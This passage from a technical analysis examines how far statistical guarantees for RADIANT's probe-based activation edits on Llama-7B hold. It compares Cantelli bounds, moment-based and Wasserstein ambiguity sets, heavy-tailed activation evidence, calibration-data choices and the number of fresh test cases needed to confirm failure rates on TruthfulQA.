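whatever the shape of the distribution. The solver has already ensured that μ and S satisfy the inequality with the chosen Γ. The share of flagged training activations that still score zero or more after the edit is therefore at most 1/(1 + Γ²). Nguyen and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their map and Cantelli's inequality.

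The table applies it to four of the values they tried, next to their benchmark results for Llama-7B.

| Γ | Bound for any shape | Bound for a single peak | Truthful × informative | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8% | 1.7% | 26.1% | 92.0% |
| 10 | 0.99% | 0.44% | 33.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 | 0.44% | 0.20% | 40.4% | 90.8% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.11% | 36.6% | 84.2% |

These bounds are far more believable than the 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ that the Gaussian formula gives at Γ = 15. Each training run used 326 questions, or about 2,400 question-and-answer pairs. The probes flag most of these pairs, so a typical head has roughly 2,000 flagged activations, and at most eight of them can stay on the undesirable side at Γ = 15.

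Raising Γ from 15 to 20 tightens the bound by 0.19 percentage points, but the share of informative answers on the benchmark falls by more than six points. A 0.1% guarantee for a distribution of any shape would need a Γ of 31.6, far above any value Nguyen and colleagues tested.

Two details of RADIANT weaken the bound in practice. First, the layer's vote can block an edit. If the vote allows edits to only half of a head's flagged activations, all the failures could fall in that half, and the bound for edited activations doubles to 0.88%. Second, the bound covers only one head, so the chance of at least one failure across all 32 heads in a layer could be as high as 14%.

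### Evidence on heavy tails

If probe scores were close to Gaussian, a bound that holds for every distribution shape would be looser than necessary. Kurtosis, the usual measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, in standard deviations. It is 3 for a Gaussian, 6 for a Laplace distribution and 9 for an exponential.

Many transformer activations have much higher kurtosis. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) found that kurtosis rose with depth and reached 271 by layer 11, where the largest 1% of coordinates accounted for 55% of the total squared magnitude. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found kurtosis above 30 for individual coordinates in Qwen2.5, particularly in its attention layers. It stayed below 10 in models that use linear attention, a variant that needs less compute.

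A certificate depends on how one probe score varies from prompt to prompt. The score mixes all 128 coordinates of a head, and mixing can hide outliers among them, but it can't make an unusual prompt typical. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports a kurtosis of about 24 in Llama-3.2-3B, at the point where the model collects the outputs of its heads. After a rotation that mixed the coordinates evenly, the kurtosis fell to 3, the Gaussian value. This seems to describe how the coordinates of an activation differ from one another, not how a score varies across prompts.

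*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to that question. It examines protein language models, using random linear combinations of activations, which are much like probe scores. When individual coordinates had heavy tails, the combinations did too, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two kurtosis values. In the protein model ESM3, layer 8 was close to Gaussian, while layer 29 had a kurtosis about 1.1 above the Gaussian value. Where tails were heavy, the largest values reached 8 or 9 standard deviations. A Gaussian variable exceeds 8 standard deviations less than once in 10¹⁵ draws, whereas Cantelli's bound allows a probability of up to 1.5%.

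The most extreme activations in a language model may matter less than their size suggests. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every model examined so far, a handful of coordinates are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that engineers first noticed such outliers when models failed after being compressed to low-precision numbers. The giant values appear at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. A constant value shifts the mean of a probe's score but does not add to its variance, so the probe's bias term can offset it.

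Maximum activation values also vary between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximums of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values, one or two directions could account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. If a head's variance were that concentrated, Σ̂ would be almost singular, and RADIANT's map, which uses the inverse square root of Σ̂, would be sensitive to small errors.

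No study here measures the tails of RADIANT's probe scores, but reinforcement learning results let us directly compare the Gaussian formula, Cantelli's bound and real failure rates. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) train agents under a Cantelli constraint that limits the probability of exceeding a cost budget to 2%. In two environments, the budget ended up about 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the average cost.

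| Environment | Gaussian estimate | Observed rate | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot with a limited battery | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Navigation around hazards | about 10⁻⁷ | 1.1% | 3.8% |

The Gaussian estimate was too low by a factor of up to two million, while Cantelli's bound was too high by a factor of 3 to 13. This caution reduced performance in a third environment, a frozen-lake game, where the Cantelli agent earned an average reward of 0.67 with a failure rate of 1.6%. A rival method that limits the average loss in the worst 2% of cases earned 0.93, with a failure rate at the 2% limit.

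### Estimated means and covariances

The bound on the training activations is exact because their mean and covariance are known. For new activations, even ones from the same source, μ̂ and Σ̂ are only estimates. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, enlarge the ambiguity set to allow for this. Their set contains every distribution of activations that satisfies

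(E[a] − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (E[a] − μ̂) ≤ γ₁

E[(a − μ̂)(a − μ̂)ᵀ] ⪯ γ₂ Σ̂

The first condition requires the true mean to lie within √γ₁ standard deviations of the estimated mean in every direction. The second limits the average squared distance from the estimated mean, in every direction, to γ₂ times the estimated variance. (The tolerance γ is a separate quantity.) Kuhn and colleagues explain that, with enough independent samples, one can choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. The certificate then includes both the probability for the edit and this confidence, which is over the draw of the sample.

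*Ambiguous Chance-Constrained Binary Programs under Mean-Covariance Information* (2016) shows that a constraint on a linear score needs only the one-dimensional version of this set. An affine edit moves the true and estimated moments together, so γ₁ and γ₂ stay the same after the edit. Suppose the true mean score is δ standard deviations higher than the estimate. The variance can then be at most γ₂ − δ², in units of the estimated variance, and Cantelli's inequality gives

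P(failure) ≤ (γ₂ − δ²) / (γ₂ + Γ² − 2Γδ)

This is largest at δ = γ₂/Γ, where it equals γ₂/Γ². If the set does not allow so large a δ, the worst case is δ = √γ₁. Setting the largest value equal to γ gives the required safety factor:

Γ = √γ₁ + √((γ₂ − γ₁)(1 − γ)/γ) if γ₁ ≤ γ·γ₂, and Γ = √(γ₂/γ) otherwise

With γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 1, this is the earlier factor for known moments.

The required sizes of γ₁ and γ₂ depend on the number of samples per dimension. A typical head has about 2,000 flagged training activations from which to estimate a 128-dimensional covariance matrix with 8,256 separate entries. If those activations were independent and had light tails, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory would imply that the true variance could be about 1.8 times the estimate in the worst direction. That corresponds to γ₁ ≈ 0.07 and γ₂ ≈ 1.9. A 5% tolerance would then need a Γ of about 6.1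 instead of 4.36, and the bound at Γ = 15 would rise from 0.44% to 0.83%.

The activations are not independent, though, because many training pairs share a question. If only the 326 questions counted as independent samples, the true variance could be about seven times the estimate. A 5% tolerance would then need a Γ of about 12.5, and the bound at Γ = 15 would be 3.5%.

The error would be much smaller for a direction chosen in advance. With 2,000 independent scores, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 3% if the scores are Gaussian, 11% if their kurtosis is 24, and 37% if it is 271. But the training data determine both the probe and the map, so the direction of the edited score is not independent of the estimation errors. Held-out activations would solve this problem. Once the probe and map are fixed, someone could edit a fresh set of flagged activations and estimate only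 the mean and standard deviation of their scores.

### Drift in the mean and the spread

Delage and Ye's set can also cover a limited distribution shift if γ₁ and γ₂ are large enough. Otherwise, a certificate for fixed moments no longer applies once the moments change.

Suppose the mean flagged score in the running example rises by one standard deviation. Because the one-dimensional edit is a straight-line rule, the mean edited score then lies 3.36 standard deviations below zero instead of 4.36, and Cantelli's bound rises from 5% to 8.1%. If the mean flagged score rises by two standard deviations, the bound is 15.2%. The table gives the bound for several changes, at Γ = 4.36 and at RADIANT's usual value.

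| Change in the flagged scores | Γ = 4.36 | Γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.44% |
| Mean rises by 1 standard deviation | 8.1% | 0.51% |
| Mean rises by 2 standard deviations | 15.2% | 0.59% |
| Standard deviation doubles | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| Mean rises by 1 and standard deviation doubles | 26.2% | 2.0% |

A wider spread weakens the guarantee more than a moderate rise in the mean does, because it multiplies how far a score can move. The last row matches the earlier example, in which the exponential distribution's mean rises from 1 to 2. At Γ = 4.36, the actual failure rate in that example rises from 0.47% to 6.9%, which exceeds the guaranteed limit of 5%. RADIANT's large Γ allows much more drift.

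To build in protection against a mean that rises by one standard deviation, a designer can simply add 1 to Γ. Protection against changes in both the mean and the spread costs more. Kuhn and colleagues describe a set that limits the Gelbrich distance, a measure of the difference between two pairs of mean and covariance. For a single score, the distance is

√((m − m̂)² + (σ − σ̂)²)

In one dimension, RADIANT minimises the square of this. If the mean and standard deviation can shift by a combined distance r, measured in the original standard deviations, the worst combination adds r√(1 + Γ²) to the required safety factor. At a 5% tolerance, this adds about 4.5 per unit of r, so a shift of r = 0.5 raises the safety factor Γ from 4.36 to 6.6.

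Moment-based sets are therefore sensitive to a few extreme values. Suppose 1% of flagged prompts in the running example come from a new source and score 51, while the rest keep their exponential distribution. The mean rises only to 1.5, but the standard deviation rises from 1 to 5.1. The new distribution lies well outside the original set, and Cantelli's upper bound on the failure rate with the new moments is 63% at Γ = 4.36. The true failure rate is about 1.5%, because the edit fails on the new prompts but still works on nearly all the others.

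## Ambiguity sets defined by Wasserstein distance

In the last example, 1% of the flagged prompts moved from an average score of 1 to a score of 51. The share that moved times the distance it moved is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. A Wasserstein ball limits this product instead of the mean and variance, so a small group of extreme scores matters much less than in a moment-based set.

### The cost of moving probability

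The Wasserstein distance between two distributions P and Q is the lowest cost of turning one into the other:

W(P, Q) = min E‖a − b‖

Here a follows P, b follows Q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. The norm ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between two activations, though other choices are possible. For single scores, the best pairing matches values in order from lowest to highest, so one can compare two samples of equal size by sorting both and averaging the gaps.

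The Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution Q with W(P̂, Q) ≤ ε, where P̂ gives each calibration activation equal weight. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) describes the radius as a transport budget and credits Pflug and Wozabal with proposing such sets in 2007. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) showed that many worst-case averages over a ball reduce to convex programs, although researchers had long expected such sets to lead to very hard optimisation problems. It also gave conditions under which the ball contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence.

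Prompts in a new language produce activations that nobody has recorded, so an ambiguity set fits the problem better if it allows probability to move to new values, as a Wasserstein ball does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular alternative, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same values. A Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite sample can therefore only reweight activations already in the sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that such a ball never contains the true distribution if that distribution is continuous.

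Non-exhaustive searches of recent preprints found no method that steers a language model under a Wasserstein ambiguity set. RADIANT, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses optimal transport to find its edit, an affine map that carries one Gaussian distribution to another with the smallest average squared distance, but its guarantee covers only a single fitted Gaussian. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies a chance constraint to fine-tuning, and Mohandas applies one to sampled text. Papers on antenna arrays combine Wasserstein balls with "steering vectors", but there the term describes how a signal from a given direction reaches each antenna. The rest of this section therefore applies general theorems to activation edits.

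### The chance constraint for a linear probe

The probe's boundary is flat, so the undesirable activations fill a half-space, the region on one side of that boundary. An edited activation a with a negative score s(a) is at distance −s(a)/‖θ‖ from this half-space, and one with a score of zero or more is already in it, so its distance is zero.

The distribution in the ball with the highest failure rate comes from moving the activations closest to the boundary across it first, since these moves add the least to the Wasserstein distance. Suppose there are 100 edited activations and none of them fails. The five nearest lie at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 from the boundary, and the sixth at 2. Each carries 1% of the probability, so moving the first five across gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.04. A ball of radius 0.04 therefore allows a failure rate of 5%. With a radius of 0.05, the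 remaining 0.01 is enough to move half of the sixth activation's probability, and the highest failure rate is 5.5%.

This greedy construction gives the exact worst case, a result that Chen and colleagues credit to two 2016 papers, one by Blanchet and Murthy and one by Gao and Kleywegt. Chen and colleagues use it to prove that, for n activations and a positive radius, the chance constraint holds for every distribution in the ball if and only if

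(1/n) × (sum of the γn smallest distances) ≥ ε

Dividing by γ turns the condition into a requirement on average distance. The γ share of activations nearest to failure must lie, on average, at least ε/γ from the boundary. This minimum is 20 times the radius ε at a 5% tolerance and 100 times at 1%. Activations that already fail count toward this share with a distance of zero.

### Conditional value-at-risk

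Xie (2018), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, reaches the same condition by putting a price λ on transport. If dᵢ is the distance of activation i from the undesirable side, the worst failure rate in the ball is

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λε + average of max(0, 1 − λdᵢ) ]

Moving an activation pays off only when λdᵢ is below 1. Requiring the result to be at most γ and rearranging gives

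ε/γ + CVaR(−d) ≤ 0

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst γ share of cases. Value-at-risk is the loss at which that share begins. Here the loss is −d, which is zero for every failed activation, however far it lies beyond the boundary.

The usual approximation replaces −d with the edited score divided by ‖θ‖, so large failures count for more than small ones. Any edit that satisfies the approximation also satisfies the exact condition, but the approximation can be stricter than necessary. Suppose the calibration data included the 1% of prompts scoring 51, and the edit had to tolerate a radius of 0.5 at γ = 5%. The exact condition would require the edit to work on original scores up to 16.7. The approximation would require it to work on scores up to 23.6, because the average includes the full size of the extreme scores.

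*On Sequential Convex Approximations of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs* (Wang, Jiang and Shen, 2026) gives an example with five scenarios in which the approximation's objective value is about three times the optimum. The exact problem, however, is NP-hard in general, and the standard exact method needs a binary variable for each sample, or roughly 2,000 for a typical RADIANT head. Wang and colleagues write the exact condition as the approximation minus a convex correction, replace the correction with a linear estimate, solve, and repeat. On portfolio problems with individual constraints, this method matched the exact optimum to the reported precision.

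For an affine edit, the approximate constraint on the original activations is

(ε/γ) ‖Gᵀθ‖ + CVaR( θᵀ(Ga + g) + ϑ ) ≤ 0

This is jointly convex in G and g. A designer could pair it with a convex objective, such as the average squared size of the edit, and drop the Gaussian assumption. Checking an existing edit is much easier and involves sorting the edited scores, taking the highest γ fraction, replacing positive scores with zero, and averaging the results.

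### Radii in the running example

The one-dimensional edit with safety factor Γ fails on original scores of 1 + Γ or more. For exponential scores with mean 1, the γ share nearest to failure consists of the scores above −ln γ. If the edit already meets the tolerance without any shift, the largest radius it can withstand is

ε = ∫ (1 + Γ − s) e^(−s) ds = γ(Γ + ln γ) + e^(−(1+Γ))

where the integral runs from −ln γ to 1 + Γ. The last term is the average excess of failing scores over the cut-off, which is exactly what the CVaR approximation gives away. Here it is tiny.

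Cantelli's factor of Γ = 4.36 keeps the failure rate within a 5% tolerance only up to a radius of 0.073, while RADIANT's usual Γ = 15 does so up to 0.60. A radius of 0.5 needs a Γ of about 13. The worst failure rate in a ball of that radius is about 18.5% at Γ = 4.36 and 4.2% at Γ = 15.

Except at small radii ε, the required factor Γ is close to ε/γ + ln(1/γ), so cutting the tolerance γ to a tenth raises Γ almost tenfold. At a radius of 0.5, a 1% tolerance requires Γ ≈ 55, and splitting a 5% tolerance over the 32 heads of a layer requires Γ ≈ 326 per head. The largest value Nguyen and colleagues tried was 20.

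A version of this result holds for any shape of score distribution. With a fixed mean and standard deviation, the highest γ share of scores can average at most √((1 − γ)/γ) standard deviations above the mean. That is Cantelli's factor again, so it is enough to have

Γ = √((1 − γ)/γ) + ε/γ

with ε in standard deviations of the edited score. At Γ = 15 and a 5% tolerance, this allows a radius of 0.53. RADIANT's solver fixes the mean and covariance of the edited training activations exactly, so every head gets at least this much protection around those activations. It is a useful margin that Nguyen and colleagues do not mention.

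### Comparison with moment-based sets

The table gives the Γ needed for a 5% tolerance under four shifts of the running example. The values in the third column apply when the designer knows the new distribution exactly. Those in the fourth column meet the tolerance for every distribution with the new mean and variance, and those in the last column meet it for every distribution within the same Wasserstein distance of the original.

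| Shift in the flagged scores | Distance | Γ, new distribution known | Γ, new mean and variance | Γ, Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.86 | 13 |
| Mean and spread both double | 1 | 5.0 | 9.7 | 23 |
| A random 2% of scores rise by 20 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 13.4 | 11 |
| 1% of prompts now score 51 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 22.6 | 13 |

The ball is a poor choice if the drift is known to be uniform. A radius of 0.5 covers a uniform rise of 0.5, but it also covers a shift in which 5% of the scores rise by 10 and the rest stay the same. The guarantee has to hold for both, so it is more conservative than uniform drift requires. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the ball limits only the average move, whereas adversarial training limits the move of every point.

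The Wasserstein ball does better than a moment-based set when a few prompts change a lot. The 2% group in the third row fits inside a ball of radius 0.5 but raises the variance from 1 to about 9. A moment-based set large enough to include that variance also includes distributions with the same variance and much higher failure rates. With Γ = 4.36, the actual failure rate would be 2.5%, but Cantelli's bound with the new moments is 36%.

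Neither kind of set contains the other. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which a tiny share of probability can move any distance within the budget, because the share shrinks as the distance grows. A ball of any positive radius therefore contains distributions with arbitrarily large variance. Conversely, the worst distribution for Cantelli's bound at Γ = 4.36 has the same mean and variance as the exponential distribution but lies at a Wasserstein distance of 0.61 from it, outside a ball of radius 0.5.

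| | Moment-based set | Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Any shape with the stated mean and covariance, or values near them | Any distribution within the transport budget |
| Handles cheaply | A moderate drift of all scores | A small group that moves far |
| Cost of a stricter tolerance | Γ grows like 1/√γ | Γ grows like ε/γ |
| Computation | RADIANT's program with a larger Γ | Easy to check; hard to optimise exactly; convex approximation |
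| Needs from the data | Mean and covariance | The individual scores nearest to failure |
| Needs from the designer | Limits on the drift in mean and covariance | A radius and a way of measuring distance |

Moment-based sets and Wasserstein balls also respond differently to more calibration data. Chen and colleagues observe that extra samples improve the estimates of the mean and covariance but do not rule out extreme distributions with the same mean and covariance. With unlimited data and no shift, a moment-based guarantee at 5% would still need Γ = 4.36 in the running example, while the Wasserstein ball could shrink to the true distribution, for which Γ = 2.0 is enough. This advantage disappears under distribution shift because the ball's radius must stay large enough to cover the shift.

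### What a radius measures

The meaning of a radius of 0.5 depends on the choice of distance measure. In the exact condition, this choice affects the dual norm of θ, which is the largest change in probe score that a move of length one can produce. With Euclidean distance and a probe of length one, the dual norm is 1, so the largest score change a move can produce equals the length of the move.

Suppose instead that the length of a move is its largest change in any single coordinate. A move of length one can then change all 128 coordinates by 1. If the probe weights them equally, the score changes by √128, or 11.3, and the same radius of 0.5 needs Γ ≈ 116. If the length is the sum of the changes in all coordinates, a move of length one changes the score by 0.088, and Γ = 3.7 is enough.

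The type-2 Wasserstein distance averages the squared distances and takes the square root, which gives long moves more weight. A uniform rise of 0.5 still counts as 0.5, but moving 5% of the scores by 10 counts as 2.2 instead of 0.5. The greedy argument works as before with squared distances, and in the running example a type-2 radius of 0.5 needs only Γ ≈ 5.0. This ball lies inside the moment-based set with a Gelbrich radius of 0.5, which needed 6.6. Type 2 is preferable if drift is expected to affect most prompts a little, but guarding against a small, very unusual group would require the ordinary distance or a much larger type-2 radius.

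The distance can also account for how activations vary. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Beamforming* (Hassas Irani, Vorobyov and Huang, 2025), a paper on antenna arrays, shows that a norm-based cost leads to a margin set by the dual norm, while a quadratic cost leads to an ellipsoid whose shape the designer chooses. The paper constrains an average rather than a probability, but the same geometry applies here. If distances are scaled by the inverse covariance of the flagged activations, the dual norm of θ becomes the standard deviation of the probe score. The radius is then measured in standard deviations, so it is comparable across heads with very different scales.

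For regression and classification, *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Si and Liu, 2026) penalizes movement more heavily along directions that outside data suggest are stable. An engineer could do the same along a probe's direction. If the penalty there were five times as large, the Γ needed for a radius of 0.5 would fall from 13 to 4.9. But this reduction comes entirely from assuming that probe scores drift little, which needs evidence from other datasets.

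The edit also changes the radius. If the original activations stay within a ball of radius ε, the edited ones stay within a ball of radius ‖G‖ε, where ‖G‖ is the largest factor by which G stretches any vector. Only the stretch in the probe's direction, ‖Gᵀθ‖/‖θ‖, affects the chance constraint. In the version of the running example with σ₀ = 0.8, this factor is 0.8, so a radius of 0.5 before the edit becomes 0.4 after it. If the certificate had to cover a radius of 0.5 after the edit, the required Γ would rise from 13 to 15.5. A certificate therefore has to state whether its radius applies before or after the edit.

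A fixed shift such as ITI's has a factor of 1, so it leaves drift unchanged. The collapsed edit with a small extra shift has a factor of zero. It gives every activation the same negative score, so the guarantee holds for every distribution and every radius, even though the edit is a poor one. RADIANT prevents this collapse with a lower limit on S, but if desirable activations vary more than flagged ones, that limit can raise the factor above 1, and the edit then amplifies drift.

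### Choosing the radius

Part of the radius has to cover sampling error. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a theorem that limits how far a sample of n independent draws can lie from the true distribution in d dimensions. The radius needed for a fixed confidence shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/max(d, 2))

At d = 128, the dimension of one head's activation, a thousand times more data would reduce the radius by only about 5%, and halving it would take 2¹²⁸ times more data.

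Points in 128 dimensions lie far apart. If the coordinates were independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1, a new activation would typically lie about 13 units from the nearest of 2,000 calibration activations. A Wasserstein ball around the sample would need at least that radius to contain the true distribution. In the running example, this would require Γ ≈ 260 at a 5% tolerance.

Real data may have fewer effective dimensions. Liu and colleagues cite estimates of about 13 for MNIST, 26 for CIFAR-10, and between 26 and 43 for ImageNet. If activations had about 26 effective dimensions, like CIFAR-10, halving the radius would still take about 67 million times as much data.

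Whether an edit fails depends only on the probe score, so the ball can be a set of distributions of that one number. The radius then shrinks at the faster rate of n^(−1/2), so a thousand times more data reduces it by a factor of about 32. As with estimated means and covariances, this holds only if the designer chooses the probe and the edit using data separate from the samples used to build the ball.

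The theorem requires tails lighter than exponential, which narrowly excludes the running example, but a direct calculation gives the same rate there. The average distance between a sample of exponential scores and the true distribution is about 0.028 for 2,000 independent scores and 0.07 for 326, the number of questions in a RADIANT training run. Even Γ = 4.36, which withstands a distance of 0.073 at a 5% tolerance, would cover the average error for 326 scores.

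In practice, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise against using the theoretical radius, because its constants are too conservative and its formula doesn't use the data. They and Xie recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, which fits on one part of the data and tests on another. But cross-validation only reveals differences within the calibration data, so if all the prompts are in English, it can't show what happens with Korean prompts.

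Under distribution shift, the radius has to be at least the sampling error plus the distance between the old and new distributions. Control engineers can sometimes calculate a radius without sampling. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L₁ Adaptive Control* (2026) certifies one from the controlled system itself and uses sampling theory only for the environment around it. Nothing comparable limits how prompts to a language model will change.

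A designer can still measure past shifts. After fixing the probe and the edit, the designer could run prompts from other languages, topics or months through the model, then sort their flagged scores and compare them with the sorted calibration scores. In the running example, switching to a language whose scores average 2 gives a distance of 1. A ball that covers this shift at a 5% tolerance needs Γ = 23, although the shift alone would need only 5.0. The measured radius covers the next language only if its scores are no farther from the calibration scores than those of the languages already tested.

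## How calibration data is chosen and what it limits

Enlarging an ambiguity set allows for more drift, but the set stays centred on the calibration data. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on weighting training examples, notes that every dataset produces its own distribution of activations at each layer. RADIANT's guarantee therefore describes only some of the activations from TruthfulQA.

### From questions to activations

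TruthfulQA's 817 questions average nine words and cover 38 categories, including conspiracies and logical falsehoods. Each question has on average about 3.2 true answers and 4.1 false ones, which gives the 5,918 labelled pairs. Li and colleagues stress that the benchmark tests only whether a model avoids common misconceptions, which is one aspect of truthfulness.

Nguyen and colleagues split the benchmark by question, so no question has answers in both the training and test sets. They use 326 questions for training, 82 for validation and 407 for testing, which together are two fewer than the full benchmark. The edit uses only training pairs.

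The benchmark's creators labelled the answers that train the probes, but language models fine-tuned as judges label the edited model's answers. The two kinds of label can disagree. Li and colleagues had people rate answers without telling them which model wrote each one, and found that their judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

RADIANT follows ITI's data processing, which reads each activation at the last token of a finished answer. ITI then applies its edit at every token the model generates, including the first, when there is no answer yet to be true or false. *ROAST* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2026) computed steering directions for Qwen3-0.6B from different token positions in its answers and measured accuracy on SST2, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. A direction from the first token gave 78.8%, the same as no edit. The 32nd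 token gave 83.1% and the last gave 85.2%. The last token also did best on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, but the differences were close to the noise.

### Prewritten answers and the model's own text

People wrote TruthfulQA's answers, whereas a model in use continues its own text. To measure the effect of this difference, Su and colleagues had the model sample 64 answers to each of 100 training questions. A verifier marked each answer right or wrong, and they computed the steering direction as the mean activation of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

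On SST2, a direction from prewritten answers scored 78.5%, no better than the unedited model. A direction from the model's own answers scored 82.7%, and normalising the vectors raised this to 85.2%. The test set has only 698 reviews, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and Su and colleagues used two random seeds. The total gain of 6.7 points is convincing, but how much each step contributed is less certain.

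Su and colleagues also compared ROAST with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a difference of means taken from prewritten answers. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions, CAA lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 78.7% to 74.1%, while ROAST raised it to 81.2%. This comparison may be unfair to CAA, because they didn't test it at any strength between 0.02 and 3.

RADIANT also takes its moments from prewritten answers, so these probably differ from the moments in use. Sampling answers from the model instead would be fast. With a 32-billion-parameter model, 64 answers to each of 100 questions took about 140 seconds on one GPU. However, sampling needs a reliable verifier, which is hard to build for open-ended writing. It also leaves out of the calibration set any question that the model always answers correctly. The sampled text comes from the unedited model, so an engineer would have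 to sample again once the edit is running.

A calibration set is also specific to one version of a model. Liu and Sreedhar found in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* that a direction that controlled cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model didn't transfer cleanly to a related model trained for reasoning, even though the two had the same architecture.

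### How the probe selects the population

The probes on Llama-7B flag 78% of desirable answers and nearly all undesirable ones, so the flagged set that RADIANT uses to estimate its mean and covariance contains about 90% of the pairs. About 38% of that set is true answers.

These proportions depend on the probe's training. With α = 1 instead of 2.5, the average probe flags 32% of the true answers and misses 32% of the false ones. The flagged set then shrinks to about half the pairs, and true answers make up 27% of it. Retraining the probe therefore changes the population the guarantee covers, even if the questions and the language model stay the same.

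The mix of true and false answers also affects the failure rate. Suppose an edit never fails on flagged true answers but fails on 8% of flagged false ones. With TruthfulQA's mix, it fails on 5% of flagged activations. If 90% of the flagged answers in deployment are false, it fails on 7.2%, even though neither kind of answer has changed.

With these conditions included, the strongest statement that holds for RADIANT at Γ = 15 without the Gaussian assumption covers one head in the edited layer of one model, and only its last-token activations on prewritten answers to 326 TruthfulQA questions. Of the activations that the head's probe flags, at most 0.44% score zero or more after the edit. Extending this bound to any other activation requires an assumption or new data.

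### Using the same examples more than once

The same 326 training questions are used to train the probe, determine which activations it flags, and estimate the mean and covariance of the flagged set. This reuse makes the training scores poor predictors of future scores, because the probe's direction partly fits chance patterns in the training data.

A simple calculation shows roughly how large this effect can be. If half of 326 independent activations are labeled true and half false at random, and each activation has 128 coordinates with standard deviation 1, the means of the two groups will be about √(4 × 128/326) = 1.25 apart by chance. Along the line between the means, the training examples will look separated by 1.25 standard deviations, while new examples will show no separation. With 2,360 independent activations, roughly the number of training pairs, the false separation would still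 be 0.47.

The resulting error can make a certificate too conservative or too optimistic. If undesirable training examples score higher than new ones, the edit is stronger than necessary. But if the probe uses a direction in which the training activations happen to vary little, the estimated spread σ̂ is too small and new activations fail more often than expected.

The more strongly scores for the same question are correlated, the less information the training set carries. With about 7.2 answers per question, n pairs carry roughly as much information about an average as n/(1 + 6.2ρ) independent pairs, where ρ is that correlation. If ρ is 0.3, the 2,360 training pairs are equivalent to about 820 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 326, one for each question.

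Nguyen and colleagues then choose Γ and α from 20 combinations by their benchmark scores on the 82 validation questions. A score of 40% on 82 questions has a standard error of 5.4 points. If all 20 combinations were equally good and their errors independent, the best would beat the average by about ten points by chance. The actual effect is smaller because every combination answers the same questions, but it still inflates the winner's validation score.

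The test questions may also have been used in making this choice. Nguyen and colleagues report a combined score of 40.36% and a truthful rate of 44.48% on validation data for the chosen settings. Their main test results for Llama-7B are identical to two decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different sets of questions. The simplest explanation is a mislabelled table.

The bound of 1/(1 + Γ²) on the training activations holds for every Γ at once, so it remains valid even when Γ is chosen after those activations are seen. A claim about new activations needs a set of activations that was not used to choose the probe, the map or Γ.

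### Counting failures on fresh cases

An engineer can freeze the whole edit, run it on fresh cases and count the failures. If n independent cases produce no failures and (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 5%, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, as in the earlier example of 299 safe responses. Allowing one failure requires more cases, and the engineer has to decide whether to allow it before looking at the results.

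| Failure rate to confirm | Cases needed, no failures | Cases needed, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.44% (the bound for any shape at Γ = 15) | 676 | 1,071 |
| 0.16% (one head's share of a 5% tolerance for 32 heads) | 1,916 | 3,035 |

These counts need no assumptions about the score distribution's shape, mean or covariance. But nobody can test the nominal tolerance of 4 × 10⁻⁵¹, because that would take about 7 × 10⁵⁰ cases.

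For a guarantee about a whole layer, the best unit to count is an answer. The engineer would record a failure if any edited activation, in any head at any token, still scores zero or more. The engineer then need not assume that heads fail independently or divide the tolerance among them. Confirming a 5% failure rate for the whole layer takes 59 answers instead of 1,916 cases for every head.

Answers count as independent only if they come from different questions. RADIANT's 407 test questions are enough to confirm a rate of 5% or 1%, but not 0.44%. Confirming 0.44% would take 676 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, leaving 141 for building the edit. Even different questions are not fully independent if they belong to the same category. For a claim about new categories, the independent cases are TruthfulQA's 38 categories, which are too few to confirm even a 5% rate.

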